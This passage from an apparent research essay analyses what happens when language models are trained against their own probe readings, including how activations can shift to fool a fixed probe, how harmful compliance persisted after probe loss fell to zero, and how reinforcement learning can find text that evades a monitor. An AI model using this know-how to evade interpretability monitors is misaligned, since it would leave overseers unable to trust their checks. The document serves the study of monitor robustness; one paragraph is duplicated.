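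*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* found that confining the probe to sensitive directions lowered its accuracy only slightly. In the linear model, this restriction would rule out neutral displacements entirely. In a real network it would only reduce them, because the sensitive directions vary with the context and the researchers averaged over many examples to get a single set of at most 128 directions. The restriction also wouldn't protect against a rotation, which moves the sensitive directions away from w along with everything else.

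### One change of weights for every text

The dimension count applies to one text at a time, but a weight change affects every text. Suppose training changes only one matrix U, by ΔU. The layer's result stays the same on activations h₁, h₂, …, h_N only if ΔU·hᵢ = 0 for every i. Each independent vector removes one dimension from the possible rows of ΔU, so after d of them the only solution is ΔU = 0. Here d is 4,096, and ordinary training text contains far more tokens than that.

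People who try to edit models without disturbing their other abilities run into this limit. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) notes that long reasoning traces can use up the available dimensions, so it uses directions that hold almost none of the activations' energy. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which is about making models forget selected material, also uses a threshold because exact zeros may not exist. The restriction that protects the material to be kept also limits how far its method can change the material to be forgotten. Similarly, an edit that spares supported claims would have a limited effect on unsupported claims with similar activations.

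Both methods keep a layer's output fixed, which is stricter than keeping the model's final probabilities fixed. Rotating the activations and adjusting the later weights to match changes layer outputs throughout the network but doesn't change the final probabilities. So the limit is severe when only one matrix is edited, but much looser when many are changed together.

The easiest displacement to apply to every text is a constant one. In the linear model, adding the same neutral vector to all activations only raises every reading by the same amount. Even this is harder in real networks, because a displacement that is nearly neutral for one text may disturb another. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* computed the most effective direction for promoting the same concept in different contexts, and in most of the models these directions had a cosine similarity below 0.2.

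### Whether training uses the room

A tight KL penalty doesn't rule out large changes in the encoding. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models can approach zero while no linear transformation turns one model's representations into the other's. Such representations differ by more than a rotation, which refitting a linear readout can always correct for. But the proof constructs these pairs deliberately, so it doesn't show how often training would produce one.

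Gradient descent doesn't choose at random among the changes that leave the outputs the same, so counting those changes can't show whether it will change the encoding or the behavior. If moving the weights in some direction leaves an objective the same, the objective's gradient is at right angles to that direction. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) surveys the consequences, and *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) works them out for training with infinitely small steps. An objective that depends only on the outputs, such as a KL penalty, therefore doesn't push a model along a rotation of its activations that leaves the outputs the same, or pull it back.

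If the reading is part of the objective and training differentiates through the readout, the objective generally has a slope along a rotation of the activations, because the rotation changes the reading. Researchers disagree about whether similar pressure arises when the reading is used only as a score in reinforcement learning. How far a training step moves along the rotation depends on how quickly each available weight change raises the reading, which a count of dimensions doesn't measure.

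## Which change gradient descent makes when it differentiates through the readout

The average reading is the sum of p(x)·r(x) over all texts, so by the product rule its gradient has two parts:

Σₓ r(x)·∇p(x) + Σₓ p(x)·∇r(x).

The first part of the gradient raises the reward by changing the model's outputs, and the second raises it by changing the readings. Developers who differentiate through the readout usually do so on texts the model has already written. Those texts are fixed, so this gives only the second part. The calculation doesn't compare supported claims with unsupported ones or make the supported ones more likely.

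By the earlier definition, all the reward this method gains on a given text comes from an encoding shift. The outputs may still change, because the layers after the readout compute them from the same activations, and how much they change depends on where the activations move.

### From the weights to the outputs

From here on, J stands for a table of slopes instead of the training objective. It has a row for each activation and a column for each weight, and each entry is the change in that activation per unit increase in that weight. A small change Δθ in the weights changes the activations by Δh = J·Δθ.

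The reading is w·h, so its gradient with respect to the weights is Jᵀw. A step of size η changes the weights by η·Jᵀw, which moves the activations by

Δh = η·JJᵀw

and raises the reading by η·wᵀJJᵀw.

Weights in the layers after the readout don't affect h, so their columns in J are zero and the step doesn't change them. The outputs change only because those layers receive different activations. If B is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations, the logits change by about η·BJJᵀw.

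The simplest case is a single matrix U that converts a vector s from the previous layer into h = Us. If training changes only U, JJᵀ is the identity matrix times the squared length of s, so all the activations are equally easy to change and h moves straight along w. Steering also moves h along w, so steering the original model should predict how the first steps of training will affect its outputs. Sadeghi and Becker's steering results therefore suggest that rewarding a readout built from class averages would change the outputs more than rewarding a probe fitted only for detection.

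In a whole network, JJᵀ adds up the contributions of all the earlier layers, and some directions are much easier to move than others. The "easiest route" for gradient descent is the one that raises the reading most per unit of weight change. The number of neutral directions doesn't appear in the formula. In the earlier linear model, the 400 coordinates that affect the outputs held about 10% of a random readout. If the weights could move those coordinates three times as far as the others, about 49% of the gain would come through those 400.

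### An example with two directions

Suppose h has two coordinates, a and b, of which only a affects the outputs, and w = (0.6, 0.8). If both coordinates are equally easy to change, a step moves h along (0.6, 0.8). A step of length 1 raises the reading by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 through a and by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 through b, so 64% of the gain comes from a change that doesn't affect the outputs.

Now suppose a unit change in the weights moves a twice as far as b. The diagonal of JJᵀ contains the squares of these sensitivities, 4 and 1, so h moves along (4 × 0.6, 1 × 0.8) = (2.4, 0.8). The contributions to the reading are now 1.44 and 0.64. The share through a rises to 69%, even though the readout is unchanged and one of the two directions is still neutral.

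These figures are for plain gradient steps. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so its first step moves every weight by about the same amount. If one weight controls a and another controls b, the shares through a become 43% and 60% instead of 36% and 69%. Which change is easiest to make therefore depends partly on the optimizer.

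### Adding a penalty on output changes

Suppose that training has to raise the reading by 1 while minimizing

½(Δa² + Δb²) + (λ/2)·Δa².

The first term penalizes changes to the weights, with both coordinates equally easy to change. The second penalizes changes to the output, in place of a KL penalty. In the solution, Δa is proportional to 0.6/(1 + λ) and Δb to 0.8. Without the output penalty (λ = 0), Δa is 0.6 and Δb is 0.8. At λ = 9, Δa falls to 0.09 and Δb rises to 1.18, so the share of the gain that comes through a drops from 36% to about 5%. The total change in the weights is only 19% longer than without the output penalty.

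Making a easier to change hardly helps. With sensitivities of 2 and 1, the same penalty cuts the share from 69% to about 6%.

A KL penalty has no effect on the first training step, because the outputs still match the reference model's and the penalty is at its minimum, where its slope is zero. As a moves, the penalty pushes back harder until it cancels the reward's push on a. Nothing pushes back on b, so b keeps rising. If the reward pushes at a constant rate and the penalty has a strength of 9, Δa settles at about 0.07. The change in a accounts for 4% of the rise in the reading by the time the reading has risen by 1, and 2% by the time it has risen by 2.

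When gradient descent differentiates through the readout, an output penalty meant as protection favors changing the encoding over changing the behavior. The penalty limits unwanted changes in what the model writes, such as imitation, but it limits the wanted changes equally, and training continues to raise the reading through whichever changes are penalized least.

The calculation so far assumes that the later layers stay fixed, but in a real run they often change, because a KL penalty depends on the outputs and so also has a gradient with respect to the later weights. Suppose those weights can add an offset e to the output, with the same penalty on its size as on changes in a or b, so that the output changes by Δa + e. At λ = 9, the best solution changes a by 0.38 and sets e to −0.34. About 23% of the gain now comes from changing a, but the outputs change by only 0.04, less than half as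 much as when the later layers were fixed. Freezing the later layers would prevent them from canceling the change in a.

### Other ways to restrain the training

The same calculation works for other penalties. The table gives the share of the gain that comes through a, with every penalty at strength 9 and the later layers fixed.

| Restraint | a and b equally easy to change | a twice as sensitive as b |
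|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 69% |
| Penalty on output changes | 5% | 6% |
| Penalty on all activation changes | 36% | 38% |
| Another task that needs b unchanged | 85% | 96% |

A penalty on activation changes applies equally to a and b. It removes most of the advantage of a coordinate that is easy to move, but it doesn't favor output-neutral changes. It also limits the gain directly, because w has length 1 and so the reading of a text can't rise by more than its activations move. A very strict penalty on the texts used for training would leave this method almost nothing to gain.

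The last row describes a task loss that depends on b. In the example, b has no effect on the outputs for the rewarded texts, but the model might need it for other texts, and a weight change affects both kinds of text. Changing b would then raise the task loss, so more of the reward gain would come from changing a. A task can also depend on the readout direction itself. For example, a model might use its estimate of factual support to decide when to hedge. An update that gave unsupported claims the same activations as supported ones would then make its hedging worse. A uniform rise along the readout direction would do less lasting damage, since the later layers could learn to subtract it.

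Freezing the early layers removes their contribution to JJᵀ, which can raise or lower the share through a. Suppose the last layer before the readout contributes 1 to both diagonal entries, and the earlier layers contribute 3 to the entry for a only. Freezing the earlier layers then lowers the share through a from 69% to 36%. If they had contributed 3 to the entry for b instead, freezing them would have raised the share from 12% to 36%. The first case may be more common. A change made in an early layer passes through several others before it reaches the readout, and the results of Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that these layers damp most directions heavily. If the directions that survive also tend to survive the layers after the readout, changes in early layers will affect the outputs more.

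If the developer freezes every weight up to the readout's layer, J is zero, and direct differentiation can't change the reading of a fixed text. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* relies on a similar separation. Byrnes writes that "the loop doesn't close" in his proposed system because the reward doesn't directly change the beliefs that the interpretability tool reads.

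Low-rank updates do not by themselves stop gradient descent from shifting activations along w. The most common kind, LoRA, keeps the original matrix fixed and adds the product PQ of two thin matrices, with P starting at zero. On the first step only P changes, and the activations move along w by η times the squared length of Qs, the same direction as when the whole matrix is trained. This shift requires only a rank-one change, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used rank 64 on every layer. A developer could restrict the movement by fixing P and training only Q, because h could then move only in the directions spanned by P's columns. If a were the only such direction, all of the gain in the example would come through a.

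### Rotating a representation or changing a circuit

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a forum post from March 2026, argues more briefly that direct differentiation will fail. Its example is a probe that detects reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. The post supposes that many parts of the model represent this behavior, while the probe reads a single direction. It argues that changing large circuits takes a long time, but "[r]otating a single representation a bit is very easy." A comment under the post ranks backpropagation through the probe last among four ways of using a readout in training.

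Gradient descent changes every weight before the readout in proportion to that weight's effect on the reading, so it can change both the representation and the circuit for cheating. The post's comparison still makes sense as a claim about how much the weights must change to produce each result. A small change to one matrix can shift the reading, while a behavior that depends on many directions in many layers may need changes in all of them. The argument is therefore strong when the behavior depends mostly on directions other than the one the probe reads, or when an output penalty discourages changes to the activations that drive the behavior.

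The argument is weak when the behavior depends heavily on the direction that the probe reads, because a small shift along that direction changes both the reading and the behavior. Refusal may be an example, since *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cites earlier work in which one direction controlled whether a model refused a request.

The gradient's effect is better described as a shift than a rotation, judging by the single-matrix case. A rotation that left the outputs the same would need matching changes in the later layers, but the readout has zero gradient with respect to those weights. If s̄ is the average input to the layer over the training texts, a step adds η·w·s̄ᵀ to U. The activation for another text with input s′ then moves by η·(s̄·s′) along w. If the inputs have a large component in common, nearly all activations move in the same direction,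 even for texts not used in training.

The experiments in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* produced this kind of shift, though their aim was to lower the reading of an unwanted concept. The researchers fitted probes for harmful text in two models that comply with harmful requests: Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals disabled, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation. They read the activations at layer 19 and trained for 50 steps. At each step, the model answered eight harmful and eight benign prompts, and the loss pushed the probe's reading of every answer token below −1. A KL penalty kept the model's predictions on a separate set of benign exchanges close to the original ones.

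When the probe stayed fixed, its loss fell to zero, but the models continued to comply with harmful requests. Their scores on StrongREJECT, which measures how much harmful help an answer gives on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. The activations for harmful and benign texts had moved together along −w and were still easy to separate. This shift was enough to lower the loss, because the loss rewarded lower readings on both kinds of text and did not reward keeping them apart. Scores also stayed above 0.40 with a group of 16 fixed nonlinear probes. The researchers plotted movement along w and only one other direction, so the activations may have changed in other ways.

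The KL penalty in these runs covered only benign exchanges, so it didn't directly penalize changes to the harmful answers, yet those answers persisted. An output penalty can make an encoding shift more likely, but the shift can evidently happen without a penalty on the outputs that the developer wants to change.

### When the readout keeps changing

The researchers got a different result when they refitted the probe after every step, using the same labeled texts and the model's current activations. The linear probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, and harmful compliance fell substantially.

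One reason may be that a uniform shift no longer keeps the loss down, because when all the activations move along −w, the refitted probe's threshold moves with them. The direction of the push also changes from step to step, which may eventually bring in directions that affect the outputs. In the two-direction example, turning the readout 90 degrees, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, −0.6), raises the share through a from 36% to 64%. With thousands of dimensions, however, the same turn could lead to other directions that barely affect the outputs.

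Fixed and refitted probes also differ in how long they affect training. A token contributes nothing to the loss once its reading is below −1, so a fixed probe soon stops changing the model, while a refitted probe can continue. Some of the improvement might come from this longer training signal, regardless of its direction.

Training with the refitted probes also changed the outputs in unintended ways. At most 1% of the responses from the checkpoints the researchers selected were explicit refusals. Many responses reinterpreted the request as something harmless or only appeared to comply, and a large share, particularly from Mistral, were disrupted text. This fits the derivation, in which the gradient moves activations without comparing possible answers.

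Nanda worries more about refitted probes than about fixed ones. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he thinks developers who train against a fixed probe can probably fit another one afterwards. He expects repeated refitting to make the technique more effective, but also to produce models whose representations are hard to probe at all. The representations did not become hard to probe in these experiments. On the checkpoints trained with refitted probes, new linear probes detected harmful text with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. But training lasted only 50 steps, which may be too short to show the effects of sustained pressure.

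A commenter on Nanda's post expected backpropagation through one probe to break mainly that probe. According to the derivation, the output of any other linear readout v at the same layer changes by η·vᵀJJᵀw. If all directions are equally easy to change, the output of a readout with the same length as w changes 90% as much as w's when their cosine is 0.9, and doesn't change when they are at right angles. Probes fitted to the same labels may therefore fail together. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tests whether ensembles of probes prevent this kind of evasion.

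### Training how much the output depends on a concept

Researchers have also trained image classifiers through concept directions, often to stop them from relying on something irrelevant, such as a watermark. Some of their losses resemble a self-read reward but optimize a different quantity.

That quantity is concept sensitivity, which measures how much an output would change if the activations moved along the concept's direction v. *α-TCAV* (2026) defines it as the gradient of a logit with respect to the activations, projected onto v. An image can have a high reading for stripes but zero sensitivity to them if the model's "zebra" logit doesn't depend on stripes.

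In a linear model, the sensitivity loss changes the weights after the readout, while the reading loss changes the weights before it. If the output is u·h, its sensitivity to the concept is u·v, which depends on the later weights u but not on the activations h. With u = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 2.6 whatever the activations are. In a real network, the sensitivity also depends on h, so the sensitivity loss can change the earlier weights too.

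*Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023) turned sensitivity into a training loss. The method takes the gradient of the classification loss with respect to a layer's activations and penalizes the absolute cosine between that gradient and v, the concept's direction. The penalty is zero when a small movement along v doesn't affect the classification loss. To make a model rely more on a concept, the method instead minimizes 1 minus the absolute cosine.

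That is a true sensitivity loss, but the version for intermediate layers is harder to classify. It replaces the classification loss with the average squared distance between an image's activations and a set of typical activations for its class, called prototypes. The gradient of this distance with respect to that layer's activations is twice the vector from the average prototype to the activations. As written, the formula therefore penalizes images whose activations differ from their class's average along the concept direction v. This constrains the encoding but doesn't measure whether the later layers use the concept.

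This version worked better in tests. On ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which color is a misleading clue, accuracy was 9.96% without prototypes or a stronger "teacher" model to supply the concept directions. That is about the same as guessing among ten digits. Prototypes alone raised accuracy to 26.97%, the teacher alone to 30.94%, and both together to 50.93%.

*From Hope to Safety* (2023) introduced another sensitivity loss, RR-ClArC, which penalizes the slope of the model's output along the direction of an unwanted feature. The paper contrasts this with methods that alter activations and affect the model's reliance on the feature only implicitly. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested RR-ClArC and other corrections on small, heavily biased image datasets. Methods based on explanations of the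 model generally did better than the alternatives, but the most consistent one added altered images to the training data and didn't penalize slopes.

*In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) uses similar concept vectors but applies them to the activations themselves again. Its method rewards activations that lie close to the space spanned by a set of relevant concept directions. With a single concept, the loss is 1 minus the absolute cosine between h and v. It therefore depends on the size of the reading relative to the length of h, and activations along −v satisfy it as well as activations along v. A second version is meant to keep activations away from a concept classifier's boundary, but the minus sign in the printed formula would have the opposite effect.

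Corbetta and colleagues nevertheless report better classification when a misleading clue disappears at test time. In their toy task, a network learned to detect squares from 300 images in which every square had diagonal stripes, and the test images had no stripes. Computing the concept vectors once at the start gave the best results, while recomputing them frequently made training unstable. The network also learned from correct task labels, so the concept loss didn't have to produce the right outputs by itself. This may explain why fixed concept vectors worked here when fixed probes failed in the language-model experiments.

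They also tried separating the two kinds of training. The network first learns the task, then trains on the concept loss alone, and finally relearns the task with only the layers after the concept layer free to change. The final stage can't distort the encoding, because the weights that produce it are frozen. But it doesn't require the later layers to use the concept, and they may still rely on other information in the activations.

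A sensitivity loss could train a model to make its willingness to assert a claim depend on its own estimate of the claim's factual support. Such a loss doesn't directly reward a higher estimate, so it removes the simplest reason to inflate the reading. It can still fail if v stays fixed while the encoding changes. Suppose a developer penalizes a résumé-screening model for sensitivity to gender along v, but the model's other training still rewards using gender. The earlier layers could learn to encode gender along a different direction, and the measured sensitivity would fall to zero while the model's scores still depended on gender.

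## What changes when the reading is only a score in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning samples texts from the model, so it has to estimate gradients from averages over those samples. Since ∇p(x) = p(x)·∇log p(x), both parts of the gradient of the average reading can take that form:

∇J = E[r(x)·∇log p(x)] + E[∇r(x)],

where E is the average over texts the model writes and J is again the average reading. A standard policy gradient keeps the output term, E[r·∇log p], and drops the encoding term, E[∇r].

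*Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) dates the method behind the output term to the 1960s and adds a ∇r term for cases where the reward depends on the weights. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) also gives a two-term estimator for such cases. Most reinforcement learning doesn't need the ∇r term. A program that counts passed tests gives the same code the same score whatever the model's weights are, so ∇r is zero. The derivation in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022), for example, assumes that the process generating the rewards doesn't depend on the weights.

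A reward read from the model's own activations violates that assumption, but a developer can still run the usual algorithm. The software computes the reading, treats it as a constant and multiplies ∇log p by it. Fel and colleagues call this detaching the score. They warn that detaching "does not freeze the reader", because the activations still change as the weights do.

A policy gradient on a self-read reward therefore follows only part of the gradient of the average reading. Suppose a model writes a supported claim half the time, with a reading of 0.9, and an unsupported claim the other half, with a reading of 0.3. The weight z is the log-odds of writing the supported claim. The weight c is added to the reading of the unsupported claim and doesn't affect the outputs. Raising z increases the average reading at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.15, and raising c increases it at a rate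 of 0.5. The full gradient would move c more than three times as far as z, but the policy gradient moves only z.

### Every answer comes from the same weights

A policy gradient compares samples, and all the samples in a batch normally come from the same weights. If the model writes the same text twice, both copies get the same reading, so the comparison can't show whether a different encoding would have scored higher. If the encoding changes between two updates and readings rise, the algorithm still only makes the higher-scoring new texts more likely, without reinforcing the weight change that caused the rise.

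The model can still raise the reading of a claim by changing the text before it. The activations at "the bridge opened in 1932" depend on the preceding text, so an opening such as "I checked three archives" might raise the reading even if the model checked nothing. Reinforcement learning can find that opening and train the model to repeat it. This is imitation rather than an encoding shift, because the text has changed and would also get a high reading from the original model's activations.

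### Methods that perturb the weights

Evolution strategies do give credit for a better-scoring encoding. They add random noise to the weights to make many slightly different copies of the model, score each copy, and move the weights toward the copies that scored best. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) gives the update as

θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) Σᵢ Zᵢ εᵢ,

where α is the learning rate, εᵢ is the noise that produced copy i, and Zᵢ is that copy's reward after subtracting the average over all N copies and dividing by their standard deviation.

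In the example above, suppose one copy has c = 0.1 and another has c = −0.1, and each reads its own answers. They write the same answers with the same probabilities, but their average readings are 0.65 and 0.55, so the update raises c. Standardizing the rewards doesn't prevent this, because it compares copies that differ in their encoding. With small noise and many copies, the update points along the full gradient, including the encoding term.

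This difference matters in practice because evolution strategies can now train large language models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports that the method raised Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy on ARC-AGI puzzles from 0.2% to 29.5% and was competitive with established reinforcement learning methods on mathematics.

ESRL, the method in *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026), combines the two approaches. It perturbs the weights to create copies of the model that give more varied answers, scores the answers by majority vote, and then trains the model to make the better ones more likely. If a developer replaced the vote with each copy's own readings, a copy with an inflated encoding would get undeservedly high scores for its answers. But the update would make those answers more likely instead of moving the weights toward the inflated copy.

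Developers could also select for encoding shifts by accident. Suppose a developer trains several models with ordinary policy gradients and keeps the checkpoint whose own activations give the highest average reading. The developer is then comparing different sets of weights, as evolution strategies do, and can end up keeping a checkpoint with inflated readings over one that writes better answers.

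### Comparing scores within a group

GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the others. The number that multiplies ∇log p, called the advantage, is

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

as *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) sets out, with a small constant ε to avoid dividing by zero. Four answers with readings of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Adding 0.1 to every reading doesn't change these advantages, and doubling every reading barely changes them. A uniform rise therefore gives GRPO no signal.

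Even without grouping, in the simplest policy gradient, a constant added to every reward cancels on average, because the probabilities of all texts sum to 1 and so E[∇log p] = 0. Using ranks removes the effect of some uneven changes too. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) scores each answer by the size of the model's own gradients on it, then replaces the scores with ranks, so a change that shifts some scores more than others has no effect unless it changes their order.

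The scale of the readings matters when a developer adds them to another reward. Suppose answer A has a task reward of 1 and a reading of 0.2, while answer B has 0.5 and 0.6. A has the higher total, 1.2 to 1.1. If the readings double, B has the higher total, 1.7 to 1.4. In their experiments on cheating, Fel and colleagues avoid this by standardizing the readout's scores within each group before combining them with the task reward.

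An encoding shift can also change which answers get the highest readings. If an unsupported claim starts to get a higher reading than a supported one, the next updates make the unsupported claim more likely, even though no gradient optimized for the shift. Byrnes similarly notes, in a correction to *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, that a policy gradient will reinforce an evasive plan that happens to occur.

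### How the encoding can still move

The encoding can shift without the encoding term because many of the weights that determine the output probabilities also determine the activations. One policy gradient step changes the weights by η·E[A(x)·∇log p(x)], so the reading of any text y changes by approximately

Δr(y) = η·E[A(x) · (∇log p(x)·∇r(y))].

The inner product multiplies each weight's effect on the log-probability of x by its effect on the reading of y, and adds up the results. It is positive if the weight changes that make x more likely also tend to raise the reading of y. Weights after the readout contribute nothing, because they don't affect the reading.

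Research on how training on one answer affects the probability of others uses similar inner products. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes an ideal case in which the inner product between any two different examples is zero, so training on one does not affect the others. It notes that this rarely holds because all examples share the same parameters. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) divides the effect into two parts, one from the similarity between two contexts' final features and one from changes to the features themselves. The similarity part comes from training the output matrix, which lies after the readout, so it can change the outputs without changing any reading.

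Reinforcing an answer makes that answer more likely, at least for a small step on that answer alone, because ∇log p(x)·∇log p(x) is a sum of squares. The same step may raise or lower the answer's reading, because ∇log p(x)·∇r(x) can have either sign.

### When the side effect has a consistent sign

The earlier network with a single trained matrix, h = Us, shows what the sign depends on. Let s be the matrix's input while the model chooses an answer, and s′ its input when the readout reads a finished text. Let g be the gradient of log p(x) with respect to h. Then

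∇log p(x)·∇r = (g·w)·(s·s′).

g·w is the rate at which steering the activations along w makes x more likely. The average over answers, E[A·(g·w)], is therefore positive when steering along w makes answers with high readings more likely. If the inputs s and s′ are also similar enough that s·s′ is positive, the side effect raises the reading.

So a policy gradient tends to inflate the readings of a readout that passes a steering test. If the outputs don't depend on the direction w at all, the policy gradient doesn't push the activations along w in this network, but direct differentiation readily moves them along such directions.

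In a numerical example using the earlier activations a and b, only a affects the outputs, and w = (0.6, 0.8). The activation a is the log-odds of writing the supported claim and starts at 0, and all the inputs have inner products of 1. The readings of 0.9 and 0.3 give advantages of +1 and −1. With η = 0.1, one step raises a by 0.05 and leaves b unchanged. Both claims' readings rise by 0.03, and the supported claim becomes 1.25 percentage points more likely, which adds 0.0075 to the average reading. The rise in both readings is the side effect, and in this invented case it accounts for 80% of the first step's gain.

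If raising *a* made the unsupported claim more likely instead, the same step would lower *a*. The outputs would still improve, but both readings would fall by 0.03 and the average reading would drop. A correct policy gradient step can therefore reduce the average reading it is meant to raise.

The side effect can also become large. For the supported claim to reach a probability of 99%, a has to rise by about 4.6, which raises both readings by about 2.8. If the later layers also learn, they can produce some of the change in the outputs, so a doesn't have to rise as much. The drift slows as the answers become more alike, because a group of identical answers has identical readings and produces no update. With direct differentiation, the drift has no such stopping point unless the loss includes one.

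At the last layer, g has a simple form. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) derives that when rewards are centered on their average, the policy gradient moves the activations toward the output vectors of tokens with above-average rewards and away from those of tokens with below-average rewards. A readout there will therefore tend to drift upward if w points toward the output vectors of the tokens in rewarded answers.

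The sign's consistency across different prompts is harder to predict. *TraPO* (2025) assumes that gradients for correct answers point in similar directions, as do gradients for incorrect answers, and argues that the two groups are nearly at right angles in very large networks. If readings followed the same pattern, reinforcing supported claims would mainly raise the readings of other supported claims, making the readout more accurate. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) analyzes a simpler model with a linear output layer, in which the inner product between contexts x and x′ is 1 + x·x′. The constant 1 connects every pair of contexts, so in a readout it would tend to move all readings together.

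Both papers are about output probabilities, so neither settles the question for readings. In the single-matrix network, the answer for two texts depends on how much their inputs have in common. A large common component raises the readings nearly uniformly. GRPO subtracts out a uniform rise, but the rise can still make a monitor with a fixed threshold useless.

The same calculation applies to a penalty on an unwanted concept. If steering along −w makes the model write less of the concept, training also tends to shift the activations along −w. Texts that still contain the concept then get lower readings than before. Wong and colleagues found drift under an ordinary reward penalty, after the model had learned to evade the probe by changing its outputs.

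### The dispute over direct pressure

In 2026, researchers disagreed publicly about how much protection detaching the score provides. Taufeeque and colleagues argued in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that standard policy gradient methods put no direct pressure on a model to change its activations to fool a probe, because the gradient never passes through the probe. A penalty on the probe's score makes the texts that trigger the probe less likely, but it doesn't train the model to write the same texts with different activations.

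A critic objected in a forum post that reinforcement learning exists to optimize things that have no usable gradient, and that it works. On this view, moving a probe from the loss into the reward only makes the model slower to exploit the probe. The delay may not even help, because weaker pressure against lies that the probe detects gives the model more time to find lies that it misses. In the critic's example, only one sampled text in 10,000 contains a lie that gets past the probe, but the critic argued that reinforcement learning routinely amplifies behavior at least that rare.

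The number of answers sampled in training supports the critic. Wong and colleagues sampled 256 answers per step for 400 steps in their coding experiments, or about 102,000 in all. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about ten times in such a run even if training never made it more common. Once it appeared, a high reward would make it more likely.

But that example is about an unusual text, so it shows how reinforcement learning finds imitations. One reply to the critic was that the two methods fail in different ways, because a score in the reward optimizes the model's outputs and changes its activations only indirectly. The critic answered that the activations are part of the network being trained, and that in a model that writes one token at a time, they also depend on its earlier outputs. The critic's points are both true and explain side effects and misleading openings,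 but the update still lacks the encoding term.

The critic answered that the activations are part of the network being trained and that, in a model that writes one token at a time, they also depend on its earlier outputs. Both points are true and explain side effects and misleading openings, but the update still lacks the encoding term.

The claim that both methods reach the same optimum is even weaker. When the reward is fixed for each text, a policy gradient estimates the true gradient of the average reward, so it is reasonable to expect it to reach the same result more slowly. When the reward is read from the model's own activations, the two methods follow different gradients. In the example with z and c, differentiating through the readout would raise c indefinitely, while a policy gradient would never change it.

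The encoding can still shift without direct pressure on it. Training can also favor such shifts over many steps, even though the gradient doesn't directly push toward them. Suppose two styles of unsupported answer start with equal readings, and reinforcing one happens to raise its reading while reinforcing the other lowers its reading. After a few updates, the first style scores better and becomes more common. Comparing each style's reading in the old and new models would show whether this had happened.

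In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda says he doesn't know how much harder it is to break a probe without gradients through it. A commenter expected backpropagation through one probe to break mainly that probe, and guessed that reinforcement learning would be worse because the model would learn to evade many probes. This is plausible for imitations, since text that only looks well sourced may score highly on every readout fitted to similar labels. It is less plausible for encoding shifts, because backpropagation through one probe can also cause shifts that affect other readouts.

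A reply to this comment noted that reward models with a linear final layer are essentially probes on the last layer's activations, and that developers have used them without serious harm to interpretability. But an ordinary reward model is a separate network, so training the policy doesn't change how the reward model encodes a text. The past use of reward models is therefore useful evidence about imitation, but little evidence about encoding shifts in the model being trained.

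### What a KL penalty does here

When the reward is differentiated directly, a KL penalty favors changing the encoding over changing the behavior. This doesn't happen with a policy gradient in the two-direction example, because the reward produces no gradient on b, so training can't raise the reward through b.

Under direct differentiation, the later layers can cancel the effect of a shift in *a*, which keeps the penalty low while the reading rises. Under a policy gradient, the reward also acts through the output probabilities, so canceling the change in the outputs would cancel the gain.

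For fixed readings, the output probabilities that maximize J − β·KL are

p(x) ∝ q(x)·exp(r(x)/β),

where q is the reference model. RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* describes this as moving the model toward a version of the reference model tilted by the reward. The ratio between an imitation and a supported claim in the trained model is their ratio in the reference model, multiplied by exp((r_imitation − r_supported)/β).

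A large enough penalty can keep an unusual output rare even when the readout scores it very highly. Suppose the reference model writes supported claims 30% of the time, with a reading of 0.9, and invents studies in a strange way 1 time in 10,000, with a reading of 1.5. At β = 0.2, the trained model would write about one invented study for every 150 supported claims. At β = 0.05, it would write about 54 invented studies for every supported claim.

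The penalty is much less effective against an imitation that was already common. If the reference model invents studies 10% of the time, the trained model at β = 0.2 would write almost seven invented studies for every supported claim. A stronger penalty would reduce that ratio, but it would also keep the model closer to its original rate of supported claims.

A KL penalty can limit the side effect on the encoding, because that effect comes from changing the outputs. If the two claims have readings of 0.9 and 0.3 and the reference model writes them equally often, the best log-odds of writing the higher-reading claim are 0.6/β, where β is the weight on the penalty. In the example where all of that change comes through a, both readings rise by 1.8 at β = 0.2 and by 0.6 at β = 0.6.

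Shared weights can also make the penalty more effective on the outputs. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* compares a model that has separate parameters for each context with one that shares them. Once the separate model puts almost all its probability on one token in some context, the penalty's pull back toward the reference model is exponentially small. In the shared model, even a small penalty can undo this collapse, because it still pulls on the shared weights through contexts where the reference model gives that token very low probability.

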